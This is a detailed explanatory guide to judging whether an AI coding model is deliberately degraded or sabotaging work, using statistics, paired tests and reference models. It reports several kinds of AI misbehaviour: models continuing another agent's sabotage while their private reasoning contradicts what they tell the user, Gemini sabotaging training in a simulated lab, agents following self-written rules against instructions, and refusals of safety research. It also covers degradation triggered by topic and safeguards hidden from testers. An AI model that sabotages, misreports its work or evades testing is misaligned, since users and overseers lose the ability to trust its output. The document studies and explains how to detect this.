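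They then gave the models a work history in which another model had already begun to sabotage the task. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A user who hands a half-finished project from one agent to another might therefore also pass on the first agent's bad conduct, though real projects rarely begin with deliberate sabotage.

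All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real work. In the institute's earlier study, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often refused safety research that they described as concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy, but a user can see a refusal and take the task elsewhere.

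None of these studies included Fable 5.2, and all of them concerned research that a model might have reason to resist. A model would have little reason to resist making pixel art or writing a GPU kernel. On this evidence, covert sabotage by Claude on its own initiative is possible but a poor first guess. Even a proven case would not by itself show that the vendor ordered the sabotage, because in the simulated laboratory Gemini sabotaged the training without any order from Google.

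### What a confession is worth

Schirano cited Claude's admissions of error, and other users treated similar apologies as proof against Anthropic. An apology is evidence of deliberate sabotage only if it is more likely after sabotage than after an honest mistake. In odds form:

odds after the apology = odds before × P(apology if deliberate) / P(apology if innocent)

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance of deliberate sabotage. If Claude would apologise in 95% of deliberate cases and 90% of innocent ones, an apology should raise her estimate only to about 1.05%. These percentages are invented, but Breunig reports that models almost always apologise to an angry user, even after a good decision. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about excellent work, and predicts that the model will give in.

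A confession is even weaker evidence of what the vendor intended. The model has no record of Anthropic's meetings, generally can't inspect its own weights, and wouldn't find a steering vector in its input. It may also have learned about the June safeguard from the internet and offer that as an explanation. Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that when researchers interviewed Mythos 5.2 about its welfare, some answers repeated wording from the internet almost exactly. The model also said people should not trust its endorsement of the document describing its values, because Anthropic had trained it on that document.

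Questioning a model can still be useful if the answers can be checked. Breunig notes that asking a model why it did something often turns up a stray remark from hundreds of lines earlier. In the simulated laboratory, the project lead asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved vectors and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini then named the file it had planted, which anyone could have opened to see the zeros. The engineer will learn more by asking which files the agent changed, and on whose instruction, than by asking whether it sabotaged her.

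### What would make a report strong

A strong report starts with the full trace of every message, tool call, file change and result from the start of the session to the failure. It also gives the model version, the effort setting and the exact instructions, including any project files and notes that the tool loaded automatically. Screenshots of the worst moments leave out the earlier remark or rule that might explain them.

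Each possible cause would leave different signs in the trace and respond to a different change.

| Possible cause | What the trace may show | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | An error with no rule or remark behind it | A correction, or sometimes just another attempt |
| Unrequested change | A passing remark, then edits to several settings | Telling the agent to change one thing at a time |
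| Overcaution | A rule that the agent wrote and later followed against instructions | Deleting the rule or starting a new session |
| Objection to the task | Reasoning about the task's purpose, then a summary that omits an edit | Giving the same work a purpose the model accepts |
| Triggered degradation by the vendor | Possibly nothing | Rewording the request so that the detector doesn't fire |

The report also needs a comparison model that starts from the same files and instructions. The reviewer shouldn't know which model wrote the code, and should list departures from the instructions instead of looking for sabotage. Astropulse's comparison would be much more persuasive if he published both versions of the code and a reviewer found the same faults without knowing which version was Claude's.

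Finally, both models should attempt the task several times. If each ignores an instruction in 20% of runs, a single trial of each has a 16% chance of making only Claude look careless. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Du (2026) first measured a 25% fall in the quality of Claude's kernels when he changed what he told it about their use, but the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive in a larger rerun.

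## Rule out chance: how large a drop has to be before it means anything

Chance alone can produce a gap like the one Du first measured. A model rarely writes the same kernel twice, so two sets of kernels from an unchanged model will usually differ in quality. Before the engineer concludes anything from a drop, she needs to know how large a drop could occur without any change to the model.

### Why the same request gives different answers

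Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable one, so in theory the same request produces the same answer.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment from September 2025 in which researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

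The differences come from rounding. A chip stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The fastest order depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore slightly shift the probabilities in the engineer's answer. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight shift can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

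Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant kernels so that the additions happen in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the server. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work the standard software finished in 26.

The variation is large enough to affect benchmark scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. It combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If a user saw that agent solve a problem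 one day and fail at it the next, this would be almost no evidence that the agent had changed.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the spread, and it cut one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

### What 50 tasks can prove

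A pass rate is an estimate, because the tester has tried only some of the tasks she could have tried. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the rate she would get from an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks,

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and for the difference between two separate rates,

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

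Suppose the engineer gives the model 50 kernel tasks in October and it passes 60% of them. In November she gives it 50 different tasks and it passes 50%. The standard errors are 6.9 and 7.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is 9.9 points, about as large as the drop. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a drop of 29 points to a rise of 9. An unchanged model would show a drop of ten points or more in roughly one in six such comparisons, so her result doesn't show that the model got worse.

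It doesn't clear the vendor either. If the model's true pass rate had dropped from 60% to 50%, a test with 50 tasks per date would find a statistically significant difference (one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time) in only about 17% of cases. This percentage is the test's power. To choose the number of tasks for each date, she can use

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

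where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 60% to 50% this comes to 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so she needs about 390 independent tasks per date. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, she would need about 1,530.

These formulas account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for differences in the tester's own equipment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model with the same harness and tasks but six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, partly because some of its approaches needed a lot of memory. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day. Adding tasks won't remove this kind of error, because if the engineer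 used a bigger machine in October, the model had that advantage on all 390 of her October tasks.

### The same tasks on both dates

Part of the uncertainty in her comparison comes from using different tasks each month, since the November tasks may simply have been harder. She can avoid this by giving the model the same 50 tasks on both dates. Miller gives the standard error for such a paired comparison as

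SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results. The more the two dates agree about which tasks are hard, the larger ρ is and the smaller the error.

The engineer's results might look like this:

| | Passed in November | Failed in November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed in October** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **Failed in October** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
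| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The pass rates are still 60% and 50%, but now she can see that eight tasks got worse and three got better. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.57, which reduces the standard error from 9.9 points to 6.5. The fall still isn't significant. But if the same pattern held in a larger test, she would need about 170 tasks to detect a fall of this size, instead of 390. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that pairing can let a test detect differences several times smaller.

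She might hope to save effort by taking five kernels and running each one 80 times, which also gives 400 results. But 80 attempts at one kernel are not 80 tasks. If each of *n* tasks gets *K* runs, then

SE² = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

Repeating the runs shrinks only the part divided by *K*. Suppose the model's chances of success on different kernels are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Five kernels with 80 runs each then give a standard error of 13 points. If she treated the 400 results as separate tasks, she would calculate 2.5 points and think her measurement was five times as precise as it is. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

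The engineer can still use repeated runs to test whether the model has got worse at those five kernels, though not at kernels in general. For this narrower question, it doesn't matter how typical the five are, and the standard error of the difference between the two dates is about 3 points. Small changes take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the 500-task benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates these error bars and paired comparisons.

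### Testing many subjects at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. Suppose a tester checks 20 domains, such as law, chemistry and kernels, for a drop, and the model hasn't changed in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If she then publishes only the domain that appeared to fall, her readers will see a significant result without knowing that she tested 19 others. She can bring the overall risk back to about 5% by testing each domain at a 0.25% threshold, but she will need nearly twice as many tasks in each domain to keep the same power.

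Users can produce the same effect even when everyone acts in good faith. If 10,000 people each ran a fair test of an unchanged model at the 5% level, about 250 would find a significant drop and 250 a significant improvement. Those who found an improvement would have little reason to complain, so most of the results posted on forums would be drops.

Averaging all domains avoids the false alarms but can hide a real change in one of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice and testing how their behaviour shifted. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. Degradation aimed at one subject would be just as easy to miss in an average.

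Kaplan also dealt with the selection problem in a way the engineer could copy. A preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour had shown the clearest shifts in two, so he wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. If the engineer picked kernels because they looked worst among 20 subjects, she should likewise write new kernel tasks and test again. If she chose kernels in advance because Anthropic had said it limited that skill, she is running one test and needs no correction.

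### Fading novelty and harder work

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that during an earlier wave of complaints, too, sceptics favoured the explanation that users notice more of a model's flaws as the novelty fades. A reader commenting on Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* adds that users also come to expect more and attempt more difficult tasks over time.

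Harder tasks alone can produce a large apparent decline. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. In a user's first week, one in five of the tasks she gives it is hard, and it succeeds 80% of the time. Two months later she trusts it more and half of her tasks are hard, so it succeeds 65% of the time. She would record a fall of 15 percentage points even though the model had not changed.

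Saved prompts are a good defence against this, unless the user saved only the ones that got brilliant answers, which may have been partly luck.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers, 2023

A comparison can be statistically significant and still rest on a badly chosen test. One example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the original result as 97.6% correct for the March version and 2.4% for the June version. Chance can't explain a gap that large on 500 questions.

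But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't carry out the divisions. In their view, all the models were equally bad at the task, and OpenAI's update had mainly reversed GPT-4's usual guess.

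Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. Their revised results break down as follows.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| On composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Overall | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" to almost everything, so it did about as well as a coin toss. The March version could tell many of the numbers apart, which doesn't fit the critics' claim that the models were equally bad. The two analyses probably disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including the even ones. The update therefore made GPT-4 worse at this task, but by much less than the original figures suggested. One likely reason is that GPT-4 no longer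 wrote out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

The study's coding result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June on 50 problems, a drop of about five standard errors. But the June version had begun adding text around its code, which stopped the programs from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 70%. A company whose software ran the code automatically would still have had a broken product in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a change in behaviour can hurt customers as much as a loss of ability.

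The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so it is not evidence of covert degradation. Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers, confirmed that they weren't alleging deliberate degradation.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and BridgeBench, April 2026

BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed". Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that the model's accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank from second to tenth.

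The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the model scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second. Most of that 2-point difference came from a single fabrication, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated any of the runs. If each task were scored as pass or fail, a score of 83% on six tasks would have a standard error of 15 points, as large as the reported fall.

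Anthropic's April postmortem later confirmed that Claude Code did have faults that month. Users of BridgeMind may well have noticed them, but BridgeMind's comparison was not evidence of them, because most of the difference between the two scores came from the 24 new tasks.

### What the public trackers can detect

Some independent developers now run the same tasks on the same model every day, which avoids the faults in BridgeMind's comparison. The most carefully documented of these projects is LiveNerf, which NinjaHawk started on 24 September, about two and a half days after the release of Opus 5.5 (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026).

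NinjaHawk asked the model 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time, so those questions would rarely reveal a small change. He kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and has run them every day since, with the same version of Claude Code and the same settings. Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The two changes from the first ten days each have a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither is significant.

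The smallest change that LiveNerf can reliably detect in a ten-day period is about 6.6 points. NinjaHawk also tested the method on changes that he made himself:

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy (± standard error) | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Reasoning effort from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

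He couldn't reliably tell from accuracy alone that an older model had replaced the current one. Answer length was a much clearer sign of reduced effort, and it stayed fairly stable in his daily measurements, so a large, lasting cut in effort is unlikely on the route he tested. A review of 80 questions found eight with answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 that were ambiguous. He disclosed these flaws but kept the questions, because changing them midway would have spoiled the comparison.

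Brown measures something closer to the engineer's work, the daily share of tasks that Claude Code and Codex solve on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. He uses each model version's first 14 days as its baseline, which was about 65% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. He then reported a drop to about 52% over roughly seven days, which he called statistically significant.

This could be a real decline, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Brown describes a week-long slide but gives a figure only for the latest day. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and a task that rejects every correct solution can't help reveal a decline. Brown also has a commercial interest in finding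 drift, because he sells a service for switching between vendors' models and promotes it in the same post.

Any tracker would be more convincing with a null test, which Kaplan borrows from how laboratories check their scales. The tester takes two independent samples from the same model and compares them as if they came from different dates. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent drift is noise. When a later comparison finds no change, the tester should also state how large a change could have gone unnoticed, as LiveNerf does. Kaplan found that none of the earlier studies of drift in deployed models had stated this.

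He also found that one of his models, when it reasoned first, answered like a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A tracker that uses only one reasoning setting could miss such a change.

LiveNerf has no questions about GPU kernels or training language models, so a safeguard like the hidden one in Fable 5 could have run for all 30 days without affecting the score.

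## Test whether the topic sets off the weakness

The engineer can now give the model the same kernel tasks, saying in some runs that the kernels are for a physics simulation and in others that they are for training a language model, and measure whether the kernels for training are worse. She can do this without access to the vendor's systems.

### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of requests. If a tester sends 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic, the chance that even one of them sets off such a detector is

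1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A tester who doesn't target the suspected category would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. She probably wouldn't notice it, because one ruined answer in 1,000 lowers her score by at most 0.1 points and looks like any other failure. Collecting 400 affected requests this way would take about 1.3 million requests. If she writes tasks in the suspected category instead, 400 requests might be enough.

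She therefore has to choose the category before she starts. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) acknowledge in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* that their own method has this limit. The method compares a model's answers with those of other vendors' models. It can confirm a suspected policy in a chosen subject, but it can't search every subject for unknown ones.

### One task, two purposes, two models

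The engineer needs kernel tasks that a program can grade. A kernel passes if its output is correct and it runs faster than a limit she fixed in advance. She writes each task in two versions that differ only in one sentence about what the kernel is for. *The Language of Security* (2026), which studied how prompts affect the security of generated code, also changed one thing at a time, making each variant of a prompt by removing exactly one clause, phrase or modifier.

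The two versions must also ask for the same thing. If the task doesn't specify a number format, a model might choose a more precise and slower one for training than for a simulation, and the kernel would miss the speed limit for a sensible reason. The engineer may also reveal the suspected purpose without noticing if she attaches her real project to the "neutral" version. The AI researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that a licence header in existing code often identifies the company or agency that owns it.

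She sends both versions to the suspected model and to a reference model from another vendor. She does all the runs in random order over the same hours, so that a server fault or a busy afternoon affects every group alike. The timing program doesn't receive the stated purpose, so it can't favour either version.

Before the first run, she writes down the number of tasks, the pass mark, the comparison she will make, and how she will handle refusals and visible fallbacks. Fable 5.2 openly sends some machine-learning requests to another model, and this will probably happen more often with one purpose than with the other. If she discards only the affected runs, the groups will no longer contain the same tasks, so she can instead drop those tasks from every group and report how many she dropped.

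### Reading the four scores

Suppose she gets these pass rates, with 400 independent tasks in each of the four groups:

| | Neutral purpose | Suspected purpose | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected model** | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| **Reference model** | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| **Extra drop** | | | **11 points** |

The reference model also did slightly worse with the suspected purpose, so she subtracts its drop from the other one. The standard error of the result combines the uncertainty of all four rates:

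SE = √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 400] ≈ 4.8 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be trivial or severe. If the true extra drop is 11 points, a test of this size will detect it only about 64% of the time, and she would need about 590 tasks per group to raise that to 80%.

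Using the same 400 tasks in every group would require fewer tasks and give a more precise estimate. If each model's results with the two purposes had a correlation of 0.57, as in the earlier example of paired tests, the standard error would fall to about 3.1 points and the interval would run from about 5 to 17.

### Why the drop needs a reference

Without the reference model, the engineer would have reported the full 15-point drop, some of which may come from the wording. Wording alone can have a large effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether Meta's LLaMA 4 could identify security flaws in C and C++ code. The model flagged 91% of the flawed programs with a neutral prompt, 82% with a positively framed one, and only 54% with a different wording of the same positive framing. With the prompt that gave 54%, false alarms on sound code also fell, from 91% to 57%, so the model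 had mostly become less likely to call any code flawed, rather than simply worse at finding flaws.

The engineer should therefore write several sentences for each purpose, so that her result doesn't depend on one phrase. She should also add a third purpose that is just as technical but doesn't involve language models, such as training a model to forecast the weather. If the kernels get worse by the same amount for that purpose, the cause is probably broader than language models.

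The choice of reference also matters, because another Claude model might have the same safeguard. Both models would then drop together, and the test would show no extra drop. Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend using several references from different vendors and with different designs. They tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, and its answers on DeepSeek's own site differed significantly from those of the other models. They found no significant difference on 100 questions about contested American politics. They warn that most of their references were Western and that Chinese ones could have given a different result.

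They also found that the same model behaved differently on different services. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such deviation when they reached it through Amazon. Meta's own chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, while the open version of the model behind it did not. The engineer's result would also apply only to the service she tested.

Finally, they checked that their method could detect a bias they had introduced themselves. They trained a small model on mixtures of DeepSeek's evasive answers and Claude's, and the measured deviation rose with DeepSeek's share. The engineer could similarly add an instruction to write simple, slow code to some of her own prompts. If her test can't detect the resulting drop, finding no drop elsewhere would mean little.

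### What a detector's mistakes do to the result

A detector will miss some requests in its category and fire on some outside it. Let *h* be the share of suspected-purpose requests it catches, *f* the share of neutral requests it catches by mistake, and *d* the number of points the pass rate falls among the requests it catches. The measured extra drop will be roughly

(*h* − *f*) × *d*

An extra drop of 11 points could come from a detector that fires on every suspected-purpose request and no neutral ones, lowering the score by 11 points each time. It could also come from one that fires on 60% of suspected-purpose requests and 10% of neutral ones, lowering the score by 22 points each time. The average can't distinguish these cases, but repeated runs of each task might show that scores fall sharply on some tasks and not at all on others.

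If the detector reacts to kernel code and ignores the stated purpose, *h* and *f* are equal, so the extra drop is zero no matter how much damage the detector does. Both of the suspected model's scores would then be low, as they would be if a skill had been withheld.

The vendor might also recognise the test. Hundreds of near-identical pairs of requests from one account don't look like a customer's normal work. A vendor that wanted to hide a safeguard could switch it off for known testers or for tasks copied from public benchmarks. New tasks, sent at an ordinary pace by several established customers, would be harder to recognise as a test.

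If the detector classifies whole accounts, as some of OpenAI's checks on Codex did, the suspected-purpose requests could lead the vendor to weaken the answers to the neutral ones too, which would shrink the difference between the two sets. The engineer can check for this by having a colleague whose account has sent only neutral tasks run the same neutral set.

Exempting testers and judging whole accounts would both tend to hide a real effect, so a clear extra drop is stronger evidence than the lack of one.

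### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known experiment of this kind is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security firm gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for to the system prompt. It tested 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added phrase, and ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests.

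Without an added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase was about 8 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

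A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. A human graded 85 of them the same way, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That accuracy is reasonable, but this kind of grader may not be blind to the condition, because a program written for a Uyghur group may well name the group. In one follow-up test, the app DeepSeek-R1 built was titled "Uyghurs Unchained".

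CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so any effect, including refusals, had to come from the weights and not from a separate detector. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so if they were independent, the 95% interval for the Tibet increase would run from about 1 to 16 points. That is barely significant for a single test, and CrowdStrike compared 120 phrases with the baseline. At the 5% level, about six of them would look significant by chance alone. CrowdStrike doesn't describe a correction for this. However, the clearest effects involved groups and places that the Chinese government considers sensitive,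 a pattern unlikely to arise by chance.

CrowdStrike also left out the most useful comparison. It tested other companies' models with the same phrases, but published their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without the phrases. Readers therefore have three of the four scores in the engineer's table, and can't tell how much of the 8-point difference another model would also have shown.

### A failed replication and two later tests

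In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz describes four attempts, made with a collaborator, to reproduce the effect. They tested two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks with five runs each, and graded the code with simple yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also tried general coding problems, and 282 samples from a security benchmark graded by conventional code-scanning software. No attempt showed a noticeable difference.

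This weakens CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't refute it. With 100 answers per phrase, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The grader in the first attempt also marked 85% of the answers without a trigger phrase as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike omitted many details of its design and that he and his collaborator had no security background.

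*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, does include scores for a reference model, comparing four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the system prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude.

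Claude's improvement makes sense, since a government customer might want safer code. But it makes Kimi look worse by comparison merely for treating both customers alike, and one reference model isn't enough to show which reaction is normal. Refusals also left Booz Allen with only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of model and trigger phrase. If models refused some tasks more than others, the scores for different customers may not cover the same mix of tasks.

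Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing political bias from Chinese models, ran a cleaner test in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same app 190 times for each named customer. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits, so it didn't rely on another model to grade them. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports that the attacks broke into 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one.

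The gap is 11 points, with a standard error of about 4.9. It is probably real for this app, but 190 attempts at one app are weak evidence about other kinds of software. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model wrote worse code for the American customer or better code for the Chinese one.

Hirundo's reference was the same Qwen model after Hirundo had removed its political training, which is the ideal kind of reference because almost everything else stays the same. Luria reports that the gap disappeared and takes this as proof that the weakness was in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, which supports that conclusion. The evidence that removing the training fixed the weakness is weaker, because even if the modified model's gap was exactly zero, the 11-point drop would have a standard error of about 7 points, so this comparison alone can't rule out chance.

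The engineer's own question has had only a small test, Du's inconclusive comparison of the kernels Claude wrote for different stated uses.

### What an extra drop can't show about intent

None of these tests shows that anyone wanted the code to be worse. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and the firm suggested that training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour elsewhere.

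CrowdStrike's earlier figures fit this explanation. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of answers to standard requests were flawed, and Tom's Hardware gives 42.1% for Islamic State projects. A general association between disapproved customers and flawed answers would cover a terrorist group that most governments condemn, while a plan to harm Beijing's political opponents wouldn't obviously include one.

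Commentators drew stronger conclusions than the data supported. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) presented the findings as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Booz Allen recommended banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work, though it admitted it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose. A customer can reasonably avoid a model that writes unreliable code, whatever the cause, but the case for doing so depends on how large and repeatable the effect is.

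The experts Fox News interviewed disagreed more about the study than about the developers' intent. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought that Booz Allen did not have enough evidence for its causal claims and that its prompts were unnatural. Heim found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers deliberately. He expected the difference to be small in practice.

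Western models also react to political labels. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave the same policy a lower score when China or Russia endorsed it than when the United States or the European Union did. A vendor could have trained a model to do this, but the model could also have learned it from millions of ordinary texts that discuss the Chinese and Russian governments with suspicion.

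The engineer's 11-point gap could also come from a detector on Anthropic's servers, a preference the model picked up in training, or a habit of writing more cautious code for large training runs. If the gap appeared or vanished overnight while the weights stayed the same, a preference in the weights could not explain it. Something around the model must have changed, but that could be a new system prompt or an accidental fault. To show intent, she would need evidence from inside the company, such as the safeguard's code, a written decision or an admission like the one Anthropic made in June.

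## Check which model is being served, from outside and from inside

So far the engineer has trusted the model name in her logs. The provider's software writes that name into each response, so a dishonest provider could write any name. Some resellers appear to do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an unofficial service that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched the patterns of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

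Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to run. The tests work fairly well on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They reveal much less about a closed model such as Fable 5.2, and some kinds of degradation can be detected only from inside the company.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the approach that later work builds on. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one source, which doesn't require grading them.

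To compare two answers, she counts the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count *k*. If *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy and *z* and *z*′ are answers from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

*D* = average *k*(*y*, *y*′) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *k*(*y*, *z*)

If both sources are the same model, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. If the models differ, answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, and *D* rises.

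Suppose the prompt is "Describe the sea in two words", and the auditor collects four answers from each source.

| Trusted copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| deep blue | bright grey |
| deep blue | bright grey |
| pale blue | pale grey |
| deep grey | bright blue |

Two answers from the trusted copy have one matching word on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. One answer from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint have an average of 7/16 of a matching word, so *D* is 1 + 1 − 2 × 7/16 = 1.125.

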